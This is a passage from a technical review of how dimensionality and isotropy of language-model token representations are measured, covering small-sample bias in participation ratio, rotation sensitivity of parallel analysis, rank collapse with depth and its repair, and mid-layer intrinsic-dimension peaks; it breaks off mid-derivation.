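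IsoScore subtracts the mean because it starts from the covariance matrix. Rudman and colleagues compared it with other measures on six properties derived from the definition of isotropy. For example, a score should not change when the cloud of points shifts or rotates, and it should rise in proportion to the number of directions in equal use. IsoScore had all six properties, while average cosine had only one, insensitivity to rotation. Because IsoScore was built from the same definition, it was always likely to do well on these tests, and the tests can't show that equal variance matters for a model.

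Rudman and Eickhoff, who helped develop IsoScore, later reported that it systematically underestimates isotropy when the number of points is not well above the number of dimensions. They noted that the error comes from the covariance matrix, not from IsoScore's own formula, so it also affects nearly all earlier work that relied on principal components.

### Too few samples

The size of this error can be worked out for the participation ratio. Draw P vectors x₁, …, x_P from noise with mean zero and a variance of 1 in each of Q dimensions. The true participation ratio is Q. The sample covariance matrix is

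S = (1/P) Σₐ xₐxₐᵀ

The participation ratio is (tr S)² / tr S², where the trace tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries or, equivalently, its eigenvalues. The expected value of tr S is Q. For the denominator,

tr S² = (1/P²) Σₐ Σ_b (xₐ · x_b)²

This double sum has P terms that pair a vector with itself. Each is about Q², because a vector's squared length is about Q. The other terms, roughly P² of them, pair two different vectors and average Q each. Therefore

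tr S² ≈ (P·Q² + P²·Q) / P² = Q²/P + Q

participation ratio ≈ Q² / (Q²/P + Q) = PQ / (P + Q)

With P = 483 samples and Q = 4,096 dimensions, this gives an estimate of 432, close to the number of samples and about a tenth of the true value. Getting within 10 per cent of the true value would require almost 37,000 samples, nine times the number of dimensions.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived a more general rule for large samples from centred data with vectors of similar length:

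1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

The formula is meant for brain recordings, where Q is the number of neurons recorded out of a much larger population and γ is the participation ratio of the full population. In a language model, every coordinate is available, so the last two terms combine into the inverse of the model's true participation ratio, and only the 1/P error remains.

This error is worst for high-dimensional clouds. With 48 samples, a true participation ratio of 50 is measured as about 24, and one of 500 as about 44, so a tenfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. The rule also predicts how IsoScore behaves in Rudman and Eickhoff's test, which uses a 768-dimensional cloud with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 in four dimensions and 1 in the rest. The cloud's participation ratio is about 666, and they give its IsoScore as 0.86. For a sample of 700 points, the rule gives a participation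 ratio of about 341 and an IsoScore of 0.44.

Their remedy, shrinkage, replaces the small sample's covariance matrix with a weighted average of that matrix and one from a much larger sample of the same distribution (75,000 points in the test). Shrinkage is useful during training, where each batch is small but a large reference sample can be prepared in advance. For a one-off measurement, anyone with the large sample could use it directly.

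Chun and colleagues instead corrected the formula. The derivation above shows where the bias comes from: the terms that pair a vector with itself. If the mean is known to be zero, one can leave them out:

PR(corrected) = ⟨‖xₐ‖² ‖x_b‖²⟩ / ⟨(xₐ · x_b)²⟩, averaged over a ≠ b

In the noise example, the numerator is Q² on average and the denominator is Q, so the ratio gives the true value Q at any sample size, apart from a small bias from dividing one estimate by another. When the mean is unknown, the full estimator needs extra terms that combine up to four different vectors. It can also correct for unrecorded coordinates by using only pairs of different coordinates. On synthetic data, the estimator recovered the true dimensionality of 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, with a slight bias in the smallest samples.

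They then applied it to a Llama 3 model with 4,096 coordinates, using the last-token vectors of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. In the last layer, the corrected estimate barely changed as they reduced the number of sentences, while the ordinary one fell. Correcting only for missing coordinates made no difference, as expected when none are missing. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low at every layer but still showed the overall rise towards the middle layers and the fall after them. The corrected estimate also showed finer changes from layer to layer. The test shows that the corrected estimate is stable, but it can't show that the estimate is accurate, because the true value for Llama 3 is unknown. The method also assumes independent samples, and tokens from one document are not independent.

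Chakraborty and colleagues measured how small samples affect comparisons between models. The ranking by participation ratio from 10 prompts had a correlation of only 0.05 with the ranking from 1,000 prompts, but with 100 prompts the correlation was at least 0.98. For some models, the values kept changing beyond 100 prompts. One model's participation ratio, as a fraction of its maximum, fell from 0.007 to 0.004, although the 1/P rule predicts a rise. One possible explanation is that larger samples are more likely to contain rare extreme tokens.

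### Axes that the model doesn't fix

Rotating a model's residual stream and adjusting its matrices to match doesn't change its predictions. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) uses such rotations to test parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components of a cloud of points reflect more than chance.

Parallel analysis compares the variance of each principal component in the data with the corresponding variances in many shuffled copies. It makes each copy by shuffling the values of each coordinate independently across tokens, which preserves the coordinate's variance but removes its correlations with other coordinates. The method then counts the leading components whose variance exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the variances from the shuffled copies, stopping at the first that doesn't.

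Karasan proved that the average covariance matrix of the shuffled data is the diagonal of the original one, with zeros elsewhere. That diagonal depends on the axes. Take a large two-dimensional cloud with variances of 3 and 1 along its principal directions. If the axes follow those directions, the shuffled data also have variances of about 3 and 1, so no component clearly stands out. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The covariance matrix becomes

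| 2 | 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |

The principal variances are still 3 and 1, but both shuffled variances are now about 2. The first component exceeds its reference, so the count rises from zero to one, although the cloud has not changed shape.

Karasan collected token vectors from 1,200 passages in four models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and rotated each model's hidden coordinates once. The observed variances stayed the same to within about one part in a million, and the random shuffles used the same seeds before and after the rotation. But the selected number of components changed for 1,141 of the 1,200 passages.

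Requiring the count to stay exactly the same is a strict test, and the changes were usually small. In a larger experiment with five models, which also standardised each coordinate, the typical change was 2 components out of about 39. But Karasan used the selected components to judge whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer, and a rotation changed a median of 26 per cent of those judgements. A control repeated the shuffles with new random seeds but no rotation, and it changed only 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the judgements.

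A better shuffling method can't fully solve this. Karasan proved that a method can't remove the correlations if it builds its reference from the data alone, preserves every coordinate's values exactly and behaves consistently under all rotations. Removing them requires giving up one of these conditions, for example by comparing the data with normally distributed noise of the same total variance. Two alternative scores that didn't use individual coordinates changed by less than one part in ten million under rotation and distinguished the passages about as well.

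Rotating the representations does not change measures computed from the covariance spectrum alone, such as effective rank, participation ratio, IsoScore and α. A rotation R turns the covariance matrix C into RᵀCR, which has the same eigenvalues. Average cosine and the neighbour-based dimensions also stay the same, because rotation preserves angles and distances.

Some remedies for outliers, such as standardising each coordinate or clipping the five highest-variance coordinates, depend on the axes, so a rotated copy of the same model can give a different result. Parupudi's measure of dominance, the share of variance in the largest single coordinate, also depends on the axes, as Parupudi acknowledges. The share in the largest principal direction, which does not, predicted the benefit of alternatives to cosine almost as well, with a correlation of 0.94 instead of 0.95. Removing principal directions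 or extreme tokens is therefore safer when the result is meant to describe the model rather than a particular choice of axes.

### Assumptions behind intrinsic dimension

TwoNN assumes that the density of points is constant out to each point's second-nearest neighbour, which can be far from true when the data has many dimensions. In a normally distributed cloud with a variance of 1 in each of 100 dimensions, two random points are about 14 units apart. Even among 1,000 points, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 11 units away, so a ball reaching that neighbour covers much of the cloud. TwoNN's estimate is then roughly half the true dimension. Rudman and colleagues found a related failure in the Levina–Bickel estimator, whose score did not rise in proportion to the number of equally used directions.

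Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose each of 1,000 coordinates carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two points with identical signals then lie about 13 units apart, and the noise spreads across all 1,000 dimensions. TwoNN relies on the shortest distances, so it can measure mostly noise. In a synthetic test with this noise level, Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the true dimension.

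Chun and colleagues' alternative computes the corrected participation ratio within a ball around each point and averages the results. As they shrank the balls, some to as few as four points, the average approached the true dimension. They tested the method on synthetic data and on recordings from a macaque's visual cortex, where it gave a much lower value than TwoNN. The method assumes that the cloud is nearly flat within each ball, because curvature would add linear directions. To remove noise, it also needs two recordings of the same inputs with independent noise. A language model normally produces the same vectors each time it reads the same text, so there is no second noisy recording. A researcher would have to decide which variation counts as noise, such as the difference between two paraphrases.

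A practical check is to run the estimator on artificial point clouds of known dimension that have the same number of points and coordinates as the real data.

### What to report with the number

A paper that reports a dimensionality should also specify at least the cloud of vectors, the centring, the sample size, the treatment of outliers and the estimator. Describing the cloud means naming the texts, the tokens taken from them, the layer, and whether the vectors come from before or after normalisation. When Chakraborty and colleagues switched between three text collections, participation ratios changed by up to a factor of three, although the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. They also measured each model at several text lengths and reported the highest value. Using the lowest value instead partly reversed the ranking by effective rank (the two rankings had a correlation of −0.31).

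A paper should report the number of separate texts as well as the number of tokens, ideally with a second estimate from half the data. It should give results with and without outliers, and say whether the outliers removed were tokens, coordinates or principal directions. It should also name the estimator and its settings: whether an effective rank uses variances or singular values, which ranks were fitted for α, and which neighbours were used for an intrinsic dimension.

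## When do a text's token representations become alike with depth?

In a network made only of attention layers, repeated averaging tends to drive all the token vectors of a text towards one vector. The skip connections of real transformers largely prevent this, although in very deep or badly initialised networks the vectors can still point in nearly the same direction. The representations of different long, repetitive texts can also become alike, through a separate mechanism that skip connections don't block.

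### Repeated averaging

Suppose a text has two tokens with vectors a and b, and a layer weights each token's own vector by 3/4 and the other's by 1/4. The outputs are ¾a + ¼b and ¼a + ¾b, which differ by ½(a − b). Each such layer halves the distance between the vectors, so ten of them reduce it to about a thousandth of its original value.

Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. Its vector stays where it is, and the others move towards it. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that as the number of layers goes to infinity, the last token's final vector comes to depend only on the first token. Their proof uses a simplified network, with the same attention weights in every layer and constant factors in place of normalisation.

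In a real network the attention weights depend on the vectors, and this speeds up the convergence. Dong and colleagues describe how far a text is from complete collapse with a matrix they call the residual. If the rows of X are the n token vectors, then

res(X) = X − 1xᵀ

where 1xᵀ is a matrix with the same vector x in every row, and x is chosen to make the residual as small as possible. The residual is zero only if all token vectors are identical. For one layer with a single attention head, Dong and colleagues proved that

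‖res(X′)‖ ≤ c · ‖res(X)‖³, with c = 4β / √d

Here X′ is the layer's output, d is the length of the query and key vectors, and β is an upper limit on the combined size of the layer's weights.

The cube comes from the way attention computes its scores. Write each token vector as x + rᵢ, a shared part and a deviation. The score that token i gives to token j is then

(x + rᵢ)ᵀW(x + rⱼ) = xᵀWx + rᵢᵀWx + xᵀWrⱼ + rᵢᵀWrⱼ

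The first two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. The third term is the same for every i, so it affects every token's attention in the same way. Only the last term, a product of two deviations, makes two tokens attend differently. The outputs of tokens i and k differ by the difference in their attention weights multiplied by the deviations rⱼ, so the difference scales as a product of three deviations. If all deviations are a tenth as large, the outputs differ by about a thousandth as much.

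Over L layers the bound becomes

‖res(X_L)‖ ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3^L)

Suppose c = 1 and the residual starts at 0.1. The upper limit on the residual is then 0.001 after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three. If each layer only halved the residual, it would take ten layers to fall from 0.1 to 0.0001. Dong and colleagues call their rate doubly exponential because the exponent, 3^L after L layers, grows exponentially with depth.

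The bound guarantees convergence only if the residual starts below 1/√c. With c = 1 and a starting residual of 2, the upper limit is 8 after one layer and 512 after two, so the bound doesn't guarantee convergence. With H heads per layer, c is H times as large as with one head. For 12 heads with d = 64, c < 1 requires β < 1/6. Ordinary weight matrices can easily exceed that, since β involves sums over whole columns of weights. Dong and colleagues consider the condition too pessimistic, because in their experiments the output collapsed under a much wider range of conditions than the theorem covers.

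### Removing the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet

Dong and colleagues tested three older language models before and after training. They ran 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies through each model and computed the size of the residual relative to the whole token matrix at every layer. When they removed the skip connections, the relative residual fell rapidly towards zero in all three models, and keeping the feed-forward blocks did not seem to help. The models did not collapse in this way with the skip connections in place.

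They caution against drawing strong conclusions from the feed-forward result. A trained feed-forward block has adapted to inputs that include the skip connection's contribution, so removing the connection gives it inputs unlike those it was trained on. They expect slower convergence in a network retrained without skip connections.

A toy experiment avoids this problem. Dong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to predict the next positions of two points moving along opposite arcs of a circle. During training they supplied the correct current positions at every step, so the network could learn the task even without a skip connection. They then fed its predictions back in as input, which is equivalent to stacking many copies of the layer. Without a skip connection or a feed-forward block, the two predicted points drifted together. The drift was clear with 32 hidden dimensions and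 hardly visible with 128, where the weights, and therefore β, were larger. Adding either component stopped the drift or greatly slowed it.

### What slows or prevents the convergence

A skip connection gives each vector a route around a block. In a network with L attention layers and H heads per layer, the number of routes that pass through exactly l heads is

(L choose l) · H^l

A network with six layers and two heads per layer has 64 routes through six heads, 12 through a single head, and one that passes through no heads and carries the original differences unchanged. Dong and colleagues used this last route to prove that infinitely many choices of weights keep the residual from shrinking at any depth. The result is limited because these choices include setting all value weights to zero, which makes the attention layers do nothing. Dong and colleagues left finding a tight lower bound for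 realistic weights as an open problem.

They also tested which routes trained networks rely on, using three six-layer models, trained to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set. Keeping only routes through a single head gave accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 respectively, while long routes did little better than guessing. At least in these small models, most of the useful computation ran along routes too short to make the token representations alike.

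Skip connections do less to keep token representations distinct in very deep networks. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, analysed networks at initialisation, when the weights are random. They assumed that every token attends equally to all tokens, which becomes exact as the dimension of the query and key vectors goes to infinity. They also replaced the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block with a linear one. A factor α₁ scales the attention output before the network adds it to the skip connection.

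Under equal attention, each attention block adds the same vector to every token, so the differences between tokens stay the same while their shared mean grows. The mean's squared length grows on average by a factor of 1 + α₁² per layer. A random linear feed-forward block enlarges the mean and the differences in proportion. Suppose the mean initially accounts for 1 per cent of the tokens' average squared length, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.01. If α₁ = 1, the mean's squared length doubles in every layer. After 12 layers it is 4,096 times as large and accounts for about 98 per cent of the total. The tokens then point in nearly the same direction, although they are no closer together than before.

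Noci and colleagues propose scaling each block's output by a factor proportional to 1/√L. The growth over the whole network is then at most (1 + 1/L)^L, which stays below e ≈ 2.7 however many layers there are. In the example, the mean's share rises from 1 per cent to less than 3 per cent.

Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, built a more detailed theory of networks at initialisation. It includes unequal attention, nonlinear functions and correlations in real text. Their method, DeepScaleLM, gives the skip connection a weight λ and the block output a weight β (unrelated to the β above), with

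λ² + β² = 1 and β² = k/N

for N layers and a small constant k, and adjusts the initial weights so that signals keep the same variance throughout. By their calculation, this keeps the correlation between tokens below 1 − 1/e², or about 0.86. They used it to train models with up to 1,000 layers, and some of their deep models outperformed shallower ones that had more parameters. The same scaling also stabilises gradients, so the better results can't be credited to token diversity alone.

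The effect of feed-forward blocks is less certain. Dong and colleagues multiply their constant c by the largest factor by which such a block can stretch the distance between two vectors. A larger factor loosens the upper limit, so convergence could be slower but need not be. Kedia and colleagues attribute a drop in the correlation between tokens to feed-forward blocks that use ReLU, a common nonlinear function, and to dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. In their simplified formula for the whole block, an input correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.75 with a dropout rate of 10 per cent. Without dropout, it becomes 0.83, and no input correlation is ever lowered. The reduction therefore appears to come from dropout, which developers switch off when the finished model runs.

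Normalisation can't undo a complete collapse, because RMSNorm leaves the angles between vectors unchanged. But its position can change how fast vectors align, although Dong and colleagues concluded that normalisation plays no role. Current models normalise only the input of each block, so later blocks make relatively smaller changes to the growing residual stream. In the 12-layer example with attention only, if the vectors start at the normalised length, the mean's share reaches about 80 per cent with this kind of normalisation, instead of 98.

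Attention masks affect which vectors mix. Dong and colleagues expected convergence to be slower with sparse random patterns, where each token attends to only some of the others, but they didn't test this. The usual causal mask still allows averaging but gives the first token a special role. According to Barbero and colleagues, Xinyi Wu and colleagues extended the theory to causal masks in 2024.

### Why a collapsed network stops learning

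One might hope that training would correct a bad initialisation. Noci and colleagues showed why it may not. If all tokens have the same value vector v, an attention head outputs

Σⱼ aⱼv = v

for any attention weights aⱼ, because the weights sum to one. Changing where a token attends changes nothing in the output. The loss then has no gradient with respect to the query and key weights, so training can't adjust them.

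With equal attention at initialisation, the expected squared gradient of the attention output with respect to the query weights is proportional to

E[ ‖X‖² · ‖C‖² ]

where C is the covariance matrix of the text's token vectors. As the cloud of tokens shrinks, C and the gradient shrink with it. The gradient of the value weights depends on the mean token and needn't vanish. Noci and colleagues also trained translation models of increasing depth. In the deeper ones the tokens were more closely aligned at the start, and training had more difficulty separating them.

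### Repairing a collapsed network

In October 2026, Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tested whether an extra term in the loss could rescue a network that had collapsed during training. They trained small language models with 12 or 24 layers and 9 to 11 million parameters. A factor α multiplied the skip connection in every block:

x ← αx + Attn(LN(x)), then x ← αx + MLP(LN(x))

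Attn is the attention block, MLP is the feed-forward block and LN is the normalisation. The factor was 1 for the first 1,500 training steps and fell to 0.02 over the next 1,500. Hofmann and Mäder subtracted the mean from the last block's token vectors and tracked the stable rank of the result. They counted a network as collapsed when this rank fell below 1.5. Healthy networks had a stable rank of nearly 8.

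Two other measurements suggest that the stable rank near 1 reflects a real loss of information rather than a single extreme token, which could also produce it. Attention was almost uniform, and the prediction loss was 7.55 to 7.63 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms), close to the 7.64 that a model would score by predicting from token frequencies alone.

Hofmann and Mäder saved the collapsed networks and continued training copies of them for 4,000 steps, with α held at 0.02 unless the treatment changed it. Their two main loss terms use Q = √(stable rank − 1):

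penalty = 1 − Q² / (width − 1)

hinge = max(0, s₀ − Q)

where s₀ is the value of Q in a healthy network. The derivative of the penalty is proportional to Q, so its corrective push fades as the network collapses. The derivative of the hinge with respect to Q stays at −1 however small Q becomes. A third term penalised high cosines between tokens.

| Treatment | Rank recovered, main study | Rank recovered, replication |
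|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Penalty, at either of two strengths | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Hinge, at either of two strengths | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Cosine term | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| α raised gradually to 1 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| α set at once to 0.1 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 10 |
| α set at once to 0.3 | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |

The hinge failed because its gradient was large in the first block and almost absent in the last, so it restored some variety near the input, which later blocks then averaged away. It was not too weak, since its gradient was typically about 9 per cent as large as that of the prediction task, compared with 0.3 per cent for the penalty, and making it ten times stronger rescued no network. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, the task gradient on the query and key weights was below 10⁻⁶ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Noci and colleagues derived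 this effect for networks at initialisation, whereas these networks had already trained.

Setting α back to 1 changes no weights, but it immediately raised the gradients on the query and key weights by a factor of about ten million or more in every block. In most networks, the rank was still low at that point and recovered with further training. Recovery required a much stronger skip connection than preventing collapse did. The networks had collapsed when α fell to 0.02 to 0.03, but when it was gradually raised again, they recovered only at values at least 12 times higher, and the 24-layer networks recovered only at 1.

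This dependence on history, known as hysteresis, is typical of first-order phase transitions, but two depths are too few to check whether the change sharpens with size. Recovery also depended on how long a network had been collapsed. After 500 or more additional steps at α = 0.02, Hofmann and Mäder raised α to 0.3 and no 24-layer network recovered, although most had recovered without the delay.

The 42 networks whose rank recovered after a change in α still finished with losses 0.21 to 0.56 nats above those of healthy networks at the same step. Some of that gap may come from training time lost during the collapse.

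Hofmann and Mäder also caused collapse by multiplying the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps in eight healthy 24-layer networks with intact skip connections. The rank fell below 1.5 within ten steps, but the query and key weights still received usable gradients, and all eight networks regained their rank without treatment. Their final losses were still 0.86 to 1.04 nats higher than those of copies that had trained normally. The size of the query and key gradients did not predict which of the eight networks would recover sooner, but the excess loss did. The gradient measurements therefore help explain why the repairs failed, but they don't reliably predict recovery.

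### Texts that become too long to tell apart

Skip connections help keep a token's representation distinct from the others in its text because they carry the token's own vector forward. But if two texts end in the same token, skip connections carry the same vector forward in both, so they can't separate the two texts. The 2024 theorem of Barbero and colleagues covers such a case, comparing a text with a copy that has one more instance of the last token at the end.

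The proof follows the final token of each text through one layer. Both tokens start from the same vector, so the skip connection contributes equally to their outputs. Attention scores are bounded, so the weight of any one token, including the extra copy, shrinks towards zero as the text grows. If the influence of position fades with distance, the weights on the remaining tokens become nearly the same in both texts. The two outputs therefore converge, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

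An even average over n tokens shows the size of the effect. If the mean is μ, adding another copy of a token with vector a moves it by

(a − μ) / (n + 1)

If n = 300 and a and μ differ by 1 in some coordinate, the shift is 0.0033. The number format bfloat16, common in language models, has eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. Rounding will often erase the shift. Quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision to save computation, should make this happen in shorter texts.

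Barbero and colleagues found that the difference between Gemma 7B's final vectors shrank when they asked the model to copy a string of ones, as it had in the counting test described earlier. Putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. A model that gives the same answer to two texts with different counts must be wrong about at least one of them. Separating the vectors makes different answers possible, but it doesn't ensure that either is correct.

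The assumption about positions matters because a position encoding whose influence doesn't fade could prevent the collapse. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, the scores run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on along one text and 0, 1, 0, 1 along the other. The total difference between the two sets of attention weights stays at about 0.92 at any length. The Gemma result is a direct measurement, so it doesn't depend on this assumption.

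The 2025 result of Barbero and colleagues that rank collapse implies this narrower kind, but not the reverse, has an exact form. If V holds the n final token vectors of a text and V̄ has their mean in every row, then

‖V − V̄‖ < Δ/2 implies ‖vₙ − vₙ₋₁‖ < Δ

The condition on the left is hard to meet for long texts because the norm adds up squared distances over all tokens. For example, if a thousand vectors each lie 0.1 from their mean, the norm is about 3.2.

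### Trained models with intact skip connections

Some of Hofmann and Mäder's networks collapsed despite containing the usual nonlinear parts, so Barbero and colleagues' (2025) claim that rank collapse really occurs only in linear systems is too strong. But the networks collapsed only under extreme conditions. At α = 0.03, every 12-layer network kept its rank. With α fixed at 1, none of 24 runs produced a collapse, even with greatly increased weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) or initial weights up to 16 times their usual size. These networks were tiny, however, and large models are deeper and wider.

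Larger trained models show some alignment between tokens. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) trained GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and intact skip connections, on Wikipedia articles. In layers 12 and 24, the most common cosine between two tokens was close to 1. Their modified attention, which carries a running average of attention scores from layer to layer, lowered the cosines and improved the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.85 to 19.61. But the modification also changes the weight of the skip connection, so the experiment doesn't show which change improved perplexity, or whether lower cosines were the reason.

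A large shared mean can also bring cosines near 1 while the tokens remain distinguishable. Dong and colleagues' relative residual has the same limitation, because with the Euclidean norm and vectors of similar length, its square is roughly one minus the average cosine. Masumura and Taki's model predicted text far better than a network with indistinguishable tokens could, which is evidence against complete collapse. Song and colleagues also found evidence against it, since representations in the deeper layers of trained models varied along many directions. However, counts like theirs, made after subtracting the mean, can't show how large the variation is relative to the mean.

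Depth alone is unlikely to make all of a text's token representations alike in current models. The main protection is their full-strength skip connections, and attention sinks in trained models also limit mixing, as the next section describes. Representations in these models can still collapse as the text gets longer, and the inputs most at risk are long runs of the same token processed at low numerical precision.

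## How does dimensionality change from layer to layer in a trained model?

Whether trained language models use the most or the fewest dimensions in their middle layers depends on how dimensionality is measured. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) found that intrinsic dimension peaks in these layers, while *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that a single direction dominates a text's token vectors there. Both papers measured Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B, so the models don't explain the difference. Much of the difference comes from the first token of each text, which only the second paper included and whose vector grows far longer than the others.

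### Two measurements of the same layers

Cheng and colleagues compared different texts. They took 20-token passages from three text collections and kept only the last token's vector from each passage. Each cloud contained 10,000 of these vectors, and they estimated its dimension with Gride, which compares the distances to near neighbours. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the tokens within a single text. They took all the token vectors of one prompt, including that of the beginning-of-sequence token that many models place before every text, and computed their matrix entropy without subtracting the mean.

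The name "compression valley" comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which also measured matrix entropy within single prompts. Entropy dipped markedly in the middle layers of models that predict the next token and more mildly in those of BERT, whose tokens can attend in both directions.

Other studies help separate the effects of the point cloud and the measure. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applied TwoNN to 5,000 tokens from a text collection, not just to last tokens. The estimated dimension still rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle-to-deep layers and declined towards the output. Lombardo and colleagues pooled tokens from many texts and found that effective rank, also an entropy-based measure, stayed high through the middle layers, so such measures don't always produce a valley.

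| Study | Cloud | Measure | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of 10,000 short texts | Gride | Peak |
| *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* | 5,000 tokens from a text collection | TwoNN | Peak |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Tokens pooled from many texts | Effective rank | High plateau |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Matrix entropy | Valley |

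A nearest-neighbour estimate counts each point once, however far away it lies, whereas matrix entropy weights each vector by its squared length. A token whose vector is 100 times as long as the others therefore counts as much as 10,000 of them. If one token in 2,000 were that long, such tokens would account for 83 per cent of the total squared length. The high plateau that Lombardo and colleagues found therefore suggests that extreme tokens had little weight in their calculation.

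### The high-dimensional middle phase

In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues had already reported an early peak in dimension in transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. They averaged the token vectors of each sequence into one point and estimated the dimension with TwoNN. In protein models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the dimension rose to about 20, 25 and 32. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers and rose again at the end. The image models had similar peaks, but their dimension fell only to about 22, and the two larger ones had a second, lower peak. Points of the same kind, such as images of one class, were most often near neighbours in the low-dimensional layers after the first peak.

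Cheng and colleagues studied five language models: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Each has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, but the estimated dimensions were only in the tens. In four of the models, the first peak in dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the end was usually smaller, though in OLMo it was as high as the first. Passages of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models they tested at that length.

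The researchers then shuffled the tokens of each text collection, which kept the word frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning. The dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained networks had no peak either, so the peak depends on both learned weights and coherent text. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) found that the dimension fell through the layers of BERT and a small Qwen model. This result doesn't contradict the peak, because the paper used a different estimator and its samples for the Qwen model were 2,000 randomly chosen token embeddings, not passages of text.

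To find out whether the peak marks a change in what the vectors encode, Cheng and colleagues compared the neighbours of each text in different layers. They used a quantity called information imbalance:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) Σᵢ rankᵢ

Each of the N texts has a nearest neighbour in layer A, and rankᵢ is the position of text i's neighbour when all texts are sorted from nearest to farthest from text i in layer B. With 10,000 texts, random neighbours have an average rank of about 5,000, which gives Δ = 1. An average rank of 500 gives Δ = 0.1.

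Neighbours in the peak layers poorly predicted neighbours in the first layer. But the peak layers of different models predicted each other's neighbours well, often with values below 0.1 (lower is better). Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted the other models' neighbours better than those models predicted theirs. Some layers outside the peaks also matched across models, so a high dimension isn't necessary for this similarity.

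Small classifiers trained on each layer's vectors became much less accurate at recovering a sentence's length around the start of the peak. Their accuracy at detecting swapped words, an out-of-place word or clauses in the wrong order reached or approached its maximum within the peak. Linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments followed the same pattern. Accuracy on these tasks mostly stayed high in later layers while the dimension fell, so the information doesn't need a high intrinsic dimension once the model has extracted it.

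This seems to conflict with Valeriani and colleagues, who found meaning most clearly in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from averaging tokens and from testing nearest neighbours instead of training a classifier. A classifier can use a direction that contributes too little to the distances between points to affect a nearest-neighbour test. Meaning could therefore become readable to a classifier during the peak but dominate the distances only in later layers.

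Models whose dimensionality peaked in earlier layers tended to be better at language modelling. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, the onset of the peak had a rank correlation of 0.65 with surprisal, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The height of the peak had a weaker correlation with surprisal (−0.46), which was not statistically significant. The evidence for a general rule is thin because the 15 combinations include only five models, and OPT's peak came much later than the other models' peaks.

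Later studies found the same broad rise and fall in more models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak TwoNN values of about 19 to 22 in six small models, although their widths ranged from 768 to 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) tested 28 models on multiple-choice questions, again using the last token. The rise and fall was clear in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks but more gradual in the residual stream. In most models, the peak came close to the layer where a confident answer first became readable.

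Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, dispute that such peaks show the true intrinsic dimension. A network layer normally stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, so it can't raise the true dimension of its input, for example by turning a line into a surface. But the estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B rose in the early layers, so Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension even in relative terms.

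The proof doesn't apply directly to last-token clouds, because a layer computes the last token's new vector from the vectors of all earlier tokens as well as its own. For example, equally long texts that end in the same token all have the same last vector before the first layer, and attention then moves these vectors apart. The cloud can therefore gain dimensions even if the vectors of the whole text, taken together, can't. But any finite set of texts produces isolated points, whose dimension in the strict mathematical sense is zero in every layer. The estimators instead measure how the points are arranged at the distances between neighbouring samples. The peak is a real change in that arrangement, though it may not be a change in the dimension of an underlying surface.

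### How one token produces a compression valley

Suppose the rows of a matrix X are a text's token vectors. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the total squared length of all the others. The squared singular values σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … add up to M + R, and σ₁² is the largest amount that any single direction can capture. The direction of the first token captures all of M and a fraction α of R, depending on how closely the other tokens align with it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues therefore obtain

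σ₁² ≥ M + αR

With c = M/R, the leading direction's share of the total is at least

p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

When p is large, the entropy is highest if the remaining directions share the rest equally. If X has rank r, this gives an upper limit:

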